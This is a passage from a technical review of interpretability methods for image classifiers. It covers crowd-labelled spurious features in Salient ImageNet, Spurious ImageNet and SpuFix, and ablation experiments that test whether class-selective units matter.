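They did this for 232 classes, mostly ones on which a standard or a robust ResNet-50 was unusually accurate or inaccurate, which gave 1,160 class-unit pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five images that most activated the unit, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the images altered to activate it more. They also saw the class's name, its definition and three example photographs. Five workers judged each pair, and each said whether the unit focused on part of the main object, on a separate object or on the background. Singla and Feizi labelled the unit core for that class if most workers chose the main object, and spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

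Of the 1,160 units, 160 were spurious, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. Spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so a longer list would probably contain more of them.

Workers' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In an early version, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers marked limbs as spurious for "dog", because a dog is still recognisable without them. The final version asked only whether the feature is part of the object, so the labels describe what a unit detects and don't show whether the network or a person needs it to recognise the object.

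The study paid 205 workers 10 cents per task. Singla and Feizi report an average of 5.66 tasks per worker, which accounts for only 1,160 answers, but five answers per pair would total 5,800, or about 28 per worker. The workers had to explain their answers, and they mentioned the heatmaps more than 1,200 times and the altered images only 29 times, so the labels depend heavily on the heatmaps. A majority can be as narrow as three to two, but Singla and Feizi published the workers' answers, so others can check how close the votes were.

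### From five images to the whole class

Each worker saw only the five images with the strongest activations, which might not represent what the unit usually detects. Singla and Feizi therefore took the 65 images that most activated the unit, about 5% of the class. A second group of workers compared the first five of these with the last five. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers said the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both sets.

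The labels now cover all of ImageNet. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that the same procedure on the other 768 classes brought the totals to 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs. At least one unit was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that 137 workers judged the added pairs, averaging about 140 tasks each, so most of the labels came from far fewer people. In the check on further images, 96% of the core labels held up, but only 87% of the spurious ones did.

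Even a label that passes this check covers only the top 5% of images, while the ranking used an average over all the images that the network assigned to the class. The label may therefore miss the feature that gave the unit its rank. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to wire fences in a few cougar photographs, but responds moderately to fur in all of them. Fur could account for most of its average contribution, and the workers would still label the unit spurious because they saw the fences. Choosing some of the images at random from the class, or choosing them in proportion to the unit's contribution, would reduce this problem.

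### Adding noise to the marked regions

To find out whether other networks use these features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the parts of the photograph where a unit was active:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The mask $m$ is the unit's activation map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged to the size of the photograph, and $\odot$ multiplies the noise by the mask at each position. They used noise rather than blacking out the region because networks are rarely trained on photographs with blacked-out patches and might fail for that reason alone.

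The clearest example is the class "drake", for which a standard ResNet-50 classifies 95.4% of the training photographs correctly. The photographs were tested with noise at $\sigma = 0.25$, which leaves their content easy to see. Noise in any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

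Drakes are atypical, though. The next table shows four spurious units that rank first for their class by contribution. Each drop is calculated from 65 photographs.

| Class | Unit | Drop in accuracy (points) | Photographs lost, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet train | 56 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Red-breasted merganser | 925 | 3.1 | 2 |
| Jellyfish | 1406 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Hippopotamus | 925 | 27.7 | 18 |

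Unit 925 probably detects water. It ranks first by contribution for both mergansers and hippopotamuses, but adding noise to its regions caused nine times as many errors on photographs of hippopotamuses as on photographs of mergansers. A high contribution therefore doesn't guarantee that corrupting the feature will reduce accuracy much. The comparison is indirect, because the ranking comes from the robust network and the errors come from a standard one. The masks are also imprecise, so noise meant for the water may cover part of a half-submerged hippopotamus.

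In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, the regions of at least one such unit mattered at least 20 points more than those of some core unit. This criterion is generous because it can compare the most damaging spurious unit with the least damaging core unit. Across all classes, Singla and Feizi found similar drops for core and spurious regions in four standard networks at every noise level, and they conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two.

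Noise can also reduce accuracy simply because networks handle noisy images badly. Singla and Feizi partly addressed this by repeating the single-unit tests with equal average amounts of noise, and they got similar results. However, the overall averages for core and spurious regions come from different sets of photographs. Adding the same amount of noise to a random part of each image would give a baseline for both.

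### Looking for the feature without the object

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter test, calling a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the prediction when the object is absent, as when a network labels an empty bird feeder "hummingbird". This tests whether the feature is sufficient for the prediction, whereas an ablation tests whether it is necessary.

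Ranking units by their average contribution can miss such features, just as ranking by mean activation put the landing-net channel last. The bird feeder is fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird photographs, so it may add little to an average. But its contribution varies a lot between photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues look for that variation.

For each photograph of a class $c$, they compute every unit's contribution $\psi_j(x) = w_{cj}a_j(x)$ and subtract the class average $\bar\psi_j$. Principal component analysis then finds the combinations of units that account for most of the differences between the photographs. If component $l$ gives unit $j$ the coefficient $v_{lj}$, it contributes

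$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\,\big(\psi_j(x)-\bar\psi_j\big)\Big)$$

to the class score. The second bracket measures how strongly the photograph shows the component, and the first converts that into a change in the score. Adding up all the components gives the class score, apart from a constant. The method has the opposite weakness to an average, because a feature that contributes equally to every photograph disappears into the constant.

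For each of the 128 components with the most variation, the program started from a plain grey image and adjusted it to raise the component's contribution. It kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine learning researcher looked at each image with five training photographs and heatmaps, and marked the component as spurious if all of them pointed to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

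Neuhaus and colleagues then sorted the nine million photographs in the OpenImages collection by how strongly they showed a component, and looked for ones without the object. They found graffiti that four different networks labelled "freight car", and plants that all four labelled "koala". Some photographs of bees on a feeder were labelled "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. These examples are much stronger evidence than a heatmap, because the prediction can't be due to an object that isn't in the photograph.

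The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed a feature associated with the class but not the object itself, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the class. Tench is one of the classes, so at least two networks classified each of its 75 photographs as a tench even though none shows the fish. This supports the idea that classifiers rely on what surrounds the fish, though InceptionV1 was not among the four networks.

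Salient ImageNet has no spurious feature for 46 of these 100 classes, including tench. The crowd workers apparently didn't mark any of the top five tench units as spurious, even though the hands had stood out in Summit. Perhaps the robust ResNet-50 represents tench differently from InceptionV1, or its units respond to the fish and the fingers together and the workers chose "main object". Neuhaus and colleagues also applied their method to Singla and Feizi's network. For hummingbirds, the top five components included the bird feeder, but the top five units did not, and they responded to similar photographs. An audit that checks only the units with the highest averages can therefore miss a feature that the network uses.

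### Removing a spurious feature from the score

Once someone has marked a component as spurious, its positive contribution can be subtracted from the class score. Neuhaus and colleagues call this SpuFix:

$$S_c^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = S_c(x) - \sum_{l\,\in\,\text{spurious}} \max\big(\alpha_l(x),\,0\big)$$

If the bird-feeder component adds 4 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix subtracts 4, but it changes nothing if the component lowers the score. The correction needs no retraining. To transfer it to another network, SpuFix finds the combination of that network's units that varies most closely with the original component over the class's training photographs.

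The table shows the effect on six networks. The spurious score is the chance that a network assigns a class a higher probability for a real photograph of that class than for a photograph of the spurious feature alone, averaged over the 100 classes. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spurious score before | Spurious score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
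| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G/14, first trained on other large datasets | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

SpuFix helped the robust network most, which makes sense because the components came from it. The gains for other networks were often small. Training on more data helped ConvNeXt-L more than SpuFix did, partly because the larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for things like bird feeders and flags.

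The scores before correction probably exaggerate how often networks make these mistakes, since Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that had already misled two of their four networks. For the same reason, networks similar to those four may look worse than others.

The accuracy columns are better evidence of importance. SpuFix removed contributions that could trigger a prediction by themselves, yet most networks recognised ImageNet photographs about as well as before, so the network often has enough other evidence when the object is visible. But overall accuracy can hide losses in the affected classes, because lowering their scores can make the network more accurate on other classes. In the robust network, several of the new errors came from classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where cropping had often removed the object from the test photograph and left only the surroundings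 as evidence.

### VisCUIT

Summit's counts can also be used to compare photographs that a network gets right with ones it gets wrong. *VisCUIT* (Lee, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), from the same university as Summit, describes a system for this. An existing program clusters photographs by their last-layer activations and picks out clusters on which the network's accuracy is less than half its overall accuracy. For each, VisCUIT finds the most similar cluster with high accuracy. It marks channels with Summit's 3% rule and shows which are often among the most active in one cluster, the other or both. Channels that are active on everything appear in the shared column, which helps with the base-rate problem.

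Lee and colleagues tested the system by training a ResNet-50 to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, after increasing how often black hair and smiling occurred together. The network was 92.1% accurate overall but 36.4% accurate in one cluster with many black-haired people, where it labelled many unsmiling people as smiling. The channels active only on this cluster responded to the area near the forehead. In the most similar successful cluster, where accuracy was 86.1%, the active channels responded to the mouth.

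Another cluster was harder to interpret by eye. The classifier was 40% accurate on it, and the cluster's distinctive channels responded to text and to textures not found on faces. When the researchers brightened the photographs, they saw signs and lights in the background and found that most of the people were athletes in stadiums. Nobody had planted this problem, which makes it a better demonstration.

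The users in these examples are hypothetical, however, and Lee and colleagues report no results from real participants. In the first example, Lee and colleagues knew what to look for, and their imagined user notices the black hair at first glance, before opening any channel. Researchers could measure what the channels add by planting various biases and giving some participants the full system and others only the clusters of photographs. Describing the channels as contributing to errors also goes beyond the evidence, since VisCUIT selects them by how active they are.

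### Labelling units automatically

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, replace the human judge with a program that uses inactive images as well as active ones. They studied units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways. In one version of the method, an image counts as active if it brings the unit to at least half its highest activation, and as inactive otherwise. The program searches a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia concepts for descriptions that fit the active images and exclude the inactive ones. Each description's score is the share of images that the description sorts correctly.

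Dalal and colleagues tested the labels by downloading up to 200 new images from Google for each word and measuring the unit's response to them. This can expose a label that fits the original photographs only by accident. The downloaded images were not always suitable. For example, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name.

For unit 5, the program produced 15 words, including "ceiling", "chair", "floor", "lamp", "table" and "window". Most furnished rooms contain nearly all of these, so the list suggests that the unit responds to interiors but doesn't show which object must be present to activate it. Broad labels were likely because the researchers chose units that were active on more than half of all the images.

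Language models that accept images can also judge units. Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each unit's top images, with maps of where the unit was active, and had it judge whether the unit responded to a single feature. At each network size, it judged 500 units that recur in separately trained models and 500 that don't, which is enough to compare the two groups. But a unit for hands holding fish would count as responding to a single feature whether or not the network used it to recognise tench.

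The main advantage of automated judges is that they cost less than human ones, and the savings grow with the size of the network. At Singla and Feizi's rate of 10 cents per answer, five answers for each of the 5,000 pairs in ImageNet cost about $2,500. Five answers for each of the 600,000 units in the largest vision models that Dravid and colleagues studied would cost about $300,000, even if workers didn't judge each unit separately for every class.

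## What happens when the units are removed

Only an experiment on the network can show whether it needs a particular unit to recognise a tench, even if crowd workers describe that unit as a detector of hands holding fish. The usual experiment is ablation, which means fixing the unit's output and counting the new errors.

The two best-known results seem to conflict, but they can both be right, mostly because the teams measured the harm from removing units differently. One team found that removing highly class-selective units does no more harm than removing unselective ones. Another found that removing a single unit can halve the accuracy on one class.

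### What to put in a unit's place

An ablated unit still has to pass some value to the next layer. Zero is the most common choice, and another is the unit's mean activation over many photographs. The zebra classifier shows how much the choice of value can matter. Its mane unit has an activation of 4 on zebras and 2 on horses, so its mean is 3 if there are equally many of each. The horse score is always 8.

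| Output of the mane unit | Zebra score on a zebra photograph | Zebra score on a horse photograph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal response | 15 | 6 | All correct |
| Zero | 3 | 0 | Every zebra labelled a horse |
| Its mean, 3 | 12 | 9 | Every horse labelled a zebra |

Setting the unit to zero or to its mean activation lowers overall accuracy from 100% to 50%. But setting it to zero makes the unit look essential for zebras and irrelevant to horses, while setting it to the mean suggests the reverse.

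In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed increasing numbers of channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting each channel to either zero or its mean at every position of the map. Setting channels to the mean did significantly more damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

The likely reason is that the rectifier leaves many channels at zero on most photographs. If a channel's activation is 0 on nine photographs in ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Clamping many such channels to their means gives the next layer weak activations from all of them at once, an input it never received in training. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using a neuron's most common activation instead, which would be zero for a channel like this.

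Researchers who study language models often prefer to replace a unit's activation with its mean rather than with zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero the more aggressive choice because a transformer's components all read from and write to a shared stream of activations, so a sudden zero can push later components outside their usual range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that using the mean deletes only the information that varies between inputs.

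The difference between mean ablation and zero ablation matters for channels that are active on every image, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to the image's frame. If the channel's response is the same on every photograph, clamping it to the mean changes nothing, but clamping it to zero removes a constant that later layers were trained with. Zero ablation could then make the channel look important for tench even though it carries no information about fish.

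Some researchers remove a unit by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero, but this may not bring its output to zero. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* on a version of the VGG-19 network with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel's values by amounts fixed after training. If this step comes after the filter, a channel whose weights and bias are zero can still output a positive constant. Morcos and colleagues avoided this problem by clamping the activations themselves.

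### How many units, and which errors to count

Removing units one at a time is the simplest design but slow. InceptionV1 has 5,488 channels, so testing each one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs takes about 274 million forward passes. Collecting the activations of every training photograph takes only 1.28 million. A ranking that predicted the damage would therefore be very useful.

Removing units one at a time can also understate what they do together. Meyes and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. Removing two units at once reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. They attributed this to overlap between the units. Testing every pair of channels in InceptionV1 would take 15 million ablations, so researchers usually remove larger sets in some chosen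 order.

In the same small network, some units mattered much more than others. The network was 94.6% accurate with all its units in place. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points overall and by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, with most of the loss on the digit 1. Removing unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4 points. Removing unit 3 lowered it by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

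Ranking the units by the overall figures alone puts unit 12 first and unit 19 well below unit 3. Finding out which units matter for the digit 1 requires the figures for each class.

Accuracy for a single class is noisier than overall accuracy. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so one changed prediction moves class accuracy by 2 points. Among 1,000 classes, some will lose a few correct predictions by chance even if the removed unit has no particular function, so a researcher who reports the largest drop needs a baseline to compare it with.

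### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues tested whether class-selective units matter more than others. They used a fully connected network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For each unit, they computed a class selectivity index, which compares the unit's mean activation on its preferred class with its mean activation on the other classes. They then set the unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images changed. The loss, which training minimises, rises whenever the correct class gets a lower probability, even if the top prediction stays the same.

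On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to no relationship, and removing a highly selective unit often did almost no damage. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which can also pick out units informative about several classes, gave similar results.

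Layer depth accounts for some of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage. Channels in later layers were more selective, and removing them did less damage. Pooling channels from all layers would therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, the early layers accounted for most of the correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship.

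They concluded that studying highly selective units, or the synthetic images that activate a unit most, may be misleading. This directly challenges systems like Summit, which display such images. But they also acknowledged that the index gives a low value to a unit with a little information about every class, and that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

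### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals but measured accuracy on each class. Their main example is AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained to sort photographs from the Places collection into 365 kinds of scene. Unit 115 in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

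These figures are consistent because every class has the same number of test photographs, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{365}\sum_{c=1}^{365}\Delta_c$$

An overall drop of 0.2 points means that the class drops add up to 73 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms supply 38 of these. The other 363 classes lose 35 points between them, or about 0.1 points each on average, and a few of them gain slightly. (The published accuracies are rounded, so the two bedroom-like classes could account for anything from about a third of the total to all of it.)

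Averaging can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one unit matters only for waterfalls and another matters a little for everything.

| Invented unit | Effect of removing it | Largest class drop | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall detector | One class loses 50 points | 50 points | 0.14 points |
| Edge detector | Every class loses half a point | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The edge detector is more than three times as important when measured by the drop in overall accuracy, but the waterfall detector is a hundred times as important when measured by the largest drop for any one class. The waterfall detector is probably more selective. Across a set of units like these, selectivity would therefore correlate negatively with the drop in overall accuracy and positively with the largest drop for a single class.

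Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units from AlexNet lowered overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Removing one unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

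Zhou and colleagues' correlations are easy to misread because they write a drop as a negative number, such as −23 for a loss of 23 points. A negative correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop therefore means that removing more selective units does more damage. Morcos and colleagues write damage as a positive number, so their correlation of −0.428 means that removing more selective units does less damage. The finding in Zhou and colleagues' work that agrees with this is a positive correlation.

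The averaging argument works well for 365 or 1,000 classes, but less well for ten. If removing a unit from a CIFAR-10 network lowered accuracy on one class by 50 points, overall accuracy would fall by 5 points, which would be easy to notice. In the small MNIST network, overall accuracy clearly dropped even when the damage was mostly to one digit. So averaging alone can't explain why Morcos and colleagues found so many selective units on MNIST whose removal had little effect, or why selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later layers on CIFAR-10. Other units with overlapping roles may have compensated for the missing one.

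### Several units at once

Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of units. For each class, they started with the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class the most, then kept adding whichever unit caused the largest further drop. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The network's average class accuracy was initially about 50%, so removing ten units eliminated roughly four-fifths of it. Removing randomly chosen sets of units made almost no difference.

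The comparison with random sets probably overstates the importance of the chosen units somewhat, because Zhou and colleagues seem to have used the same validation photographs to choose the units and to measure the damage. Removing some units looks harmful only because a few borderline photographs happened to change label, and a search for the most damaging removals will tend to select those units. Such luck can hardly explain a gap of 28 points, but the true gap may be smaller.

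Zhou and colleagues tested how well a unit's selectivity predicts which class its removal harms most. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, fitted a simple classifier on units from three of the copies, and tested it on units from the other two. Given a unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, the classifier picked the correct class 38% of the time, which is far better than guessing. Some of the errors must come from near ties between classes, such as bedrooms and youth hostels. Even so, removing a unit often harms another class more than the one the unit responds to most.

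### Random directions as a baseline

Removing anything from a layer might hurt some class. To check that individual units are special, Zhou and colleagues compared them with random combinations of units. If $a$ is the list of a layer's activations at one position, and $q$ is a list of the same length whose squares add up to one, then

$$a' = a - (q \cdot a)\,q$$

removes everything in $a$ that lies in the direction $q$. If $q$ is 1 for a single unit and 0 for the rest, the formula sets that unit to zero, which is an ordinary ablation. If $q$ is random, it takes away a mixture to which every unit contributes a little. Zhou and colleagues carried this out by rotating the activations at random, setting one coordinate of the rotated list to zero and rotating back. The rotation alone loses no information, so any damage comes from the missing coordinate.

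In AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the most affected class more than removing a random direction did. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The comparison with random directions also accounts for chance losses, since luck inflates the largest drop among hundreds of classes in both cases.

A random mixture is a weak baseline, however, because it has no particular relation to beds or waterfalls, so a bed detector would be expected to matter more to bedrooms. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suggest a harder comparison: finding the combination of units that best represents a feature, such as curves, and removing it. If this hurts performance on images with curves more than removing the best single curve unit does, the network relies more on the combination, and a ranking of single units would miss part of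 what the network uses.

The result also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, and separately tried dropout on the last convolutional layer, which switches off a random half of the channels at each training step. Both reduced the largest drops in class accuracy. Dropout had a much stronger effect, presumably because no class can depend on a channel that is missing half the time. The layer before the one with dropout became more specialised, perhaps compensating for the change. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks by default, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the networks rather than from how each team counted errors.

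### Replications and related tests

Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original finding for single units in 2018, and that Kanda and colleagues replicated it in 2020. But when Amjad and colleagues removed many units one after another, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. This fits the idea that a unit can seem unimportant when removed alone because other units overlap with it.

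More recent work on audio supports the class-level result. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identifies neurons in a general-purpose audio network that respond specifically to certain classes. Silencing 22 neurons shared by the "angry" and "happy" classes lowered accuracy on those two emotions and had little effect on the other classes. Silencing random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes.

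*Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar shortcut, the assumption that large weights are the important ones. It uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, so its experiment doesn't settle the dispute about units. The experiment compared the largest tenth of the weights with the tenth whose individual removal most affected accuracy, on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The two sets overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with about 10% for unrelated rankings. A weight's size, like a unit's selectivity, therefore gives some information about importance but is a poor substitute for measuring it.

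### Keeping only twenty units

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, dealt with the selection problem by using separate photographs for ranking and testing. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the units by how much damage removing each one alone did on training photographs. They then removed the top units together and measured the damage on validation photographs, so units that ranked highly by chance did not inflate the result.

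The accuracy for a single class comes from a two-way test in which half of the photographs show the class and half show other scenes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Units of the last convolutional layer | Ski resort, two-way accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
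| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a two-way accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Under the same assumption, it recognises about 28% without the top four units and 7% without the top twenty.

Other classes show the same pattern as ski resorts. On average over all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced two-way accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points.

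Removing the 20 ski-resort units also reduced accuracy on other scenes. Ski resorts are one class in 365, so failing to recognise any of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so more than half of the loss came from other classes. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best match a recognisable concept tend to be important to many classes, as one would expect of a unit that detects snow or trees.

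The last row of the table shows whether the twenty units are enough by themselves, not whether the network needs them. Accuracy on ski resorts fell only 3.7 points when the other 492 units were removed, so the twenty units clearly carry most of the information about ski resorts. But accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%, so the network lost nearly everything else. Telling ski resorts apart from a mixture of kitchens, beaches and airports is also much easier than picking the right label out of 365.

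Testing whether twenty units are enough by keeping only those units may also depend heavily on the replacement value, because the test replaces almost the whole layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports such a case in a language model. When the researchers replaced the components they had identified, using zero, the mean or a value from another input gave results within seven points of one another. When they kept only those components and replaced the rest, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with values from other inputs. Bau and colleagues used zero. Their network, VGG-16, is very different from a language model, so the same gap may not appear there, but repeating the test with mean activations would show whether the twenty units are enough.

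For activation aggregation, the main limitation is that Bau and colleagues ranked units by the damage measured when they were removed. Their experiment shows that the network concentrates what it needs for a class in a few units, but not that those units can be identified by their activity. They report that the important units are mostly positively correlated with their class, meaning that they tend to be more active on photographs of it, but many unimportant units could be just as active.

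### Silencing units chosen by their activity

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, come closer to answering the question because they chose units by their activity and then measured the damage from removing them. They used an AlexNet trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories from the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. The classifier's top five answers included the right category 61.5% of the time.

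They then borrowed a method from brain imaging. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and used a statistical test to find the units in each layer that responded more to one kind of picture than to the others. They set all the face units in the network to zero, did the same with each of the other groups, and measured how much accuracy changed on every ImageNet category.

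Removing each group of units damaged different categories. The ten categories most harmed by removing the face units dropped 53.2 points on average, while removing the scene units raised the same ten by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues picked these ten categories using one set of photographs and measured the loss on another. ImageNet has no category for faces. The hardest-hit categories included several breeds of dog, as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people.

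To test whether activity predicts the loss of accuracy, they also compared the face units' mean activation for each category before removal with the change in that category's accuracy afterwards. The correlation was −0.61, so categories that activated the face units more tended to lose more accuracy. The average correlation over the four groups was −0.57. With random groups of the same size, the correlation was close to zero. When they removed only the most face-selective 1% of units in each layer, the correlation was still −0.54.

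This is good evidence that categories that activate a group of units more strongly also tend to depend on it more, though the relationship is far from perfect. A correlation of −0.57 means that activity accounts for about a third of the variation in damage between categories. Prince and colleagues fixed a group of units and compared 1,000 categories, whereas Summit fixes a category and ranks units. Activity can track damage across categories without tracking it across units, as two invented units show.

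| Unit | Activation on tench | Activation on goldfish | Weight in both scores | Loss to the tench score | Loss to the goldfish score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scales | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Each unit matters more for the fish that activates it more, so activation and importance agree perfectly when each unit is compared across categories. But ranking the units for tench by activation puts the water unit first, although removing the scales unit lowers the tench score six times as much. Comparing categories avoids the problem of units having different activation ranges and weights, because each unit is compared only with itself.

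### Training a network without selective units

All of these experiments remove units from a network that learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that such an ablation can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training. Normally, training reduces the classification error. They added a term for selectivity:

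$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units of each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ makes the loss rise with selectivity, so training lowers selectivity, and a positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. They trained 20 copies of each network for every setting. Tiny ImageNet, one of the two datasets, is a reduced version of ImageNet.

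| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity, compared with normal training | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times lower | Up 2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | About 3 times lower | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | Down 0.5 points |
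| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | Down about 1 point |

In ResNet18, the best setting raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60% while mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Accuracy fell below normal only when selectivity dropped to about 0.10. Pushing selectivity up reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and the strongest push lowered it to about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity across units. Instead of one tench unit, it might have several units that each respond to many classes but whose weighted sum responds only to tench. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos first compared the activations of penalised and normal networks with a method that ignores rotations and similar changes. Penalised networks resembled normal ones less than they resembled each other, which would not be expected if the penalty had only rotated the representation.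 They then searched for the most selective weighted sums of units they could find, and these also became less selective as the penalty grew.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity that a weighted sum could reach hardly changed, whatever the penalty. This makes sense because the output layer has to separate the classes using weighted sums of what those layers supply. The class information remained near the output, though single units showed less of it.

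These results are strong evidence that networks can classify images well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos go further and suggest that examining class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers about how networks work. The results don't establish this for a particular network. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet did worse on bedrooms without its bed unit, and that finding holds even though another AlexNet could have learned to recognise bedrooms some other way.

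Ablating a unit tests whether this network uses it, but testing whether a network must have such units requires changing the training. Ablation is the relevant experiment for someone checking why a deployed classifier labels hands as a tench, because the classifier's weights are already fixed. Someone who wants to know whether all good classifiers contain tench detectors needs the training experiment.

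A unit that responds only slightly more to some classes than to others has a low selectivity index, but the network may still depend on it to tell those classes apart. Researchers could run Zhou and colleagues' class-by-class ablations on their low-selectivity networks to find out whether those networks had become more or less dependent on single units.

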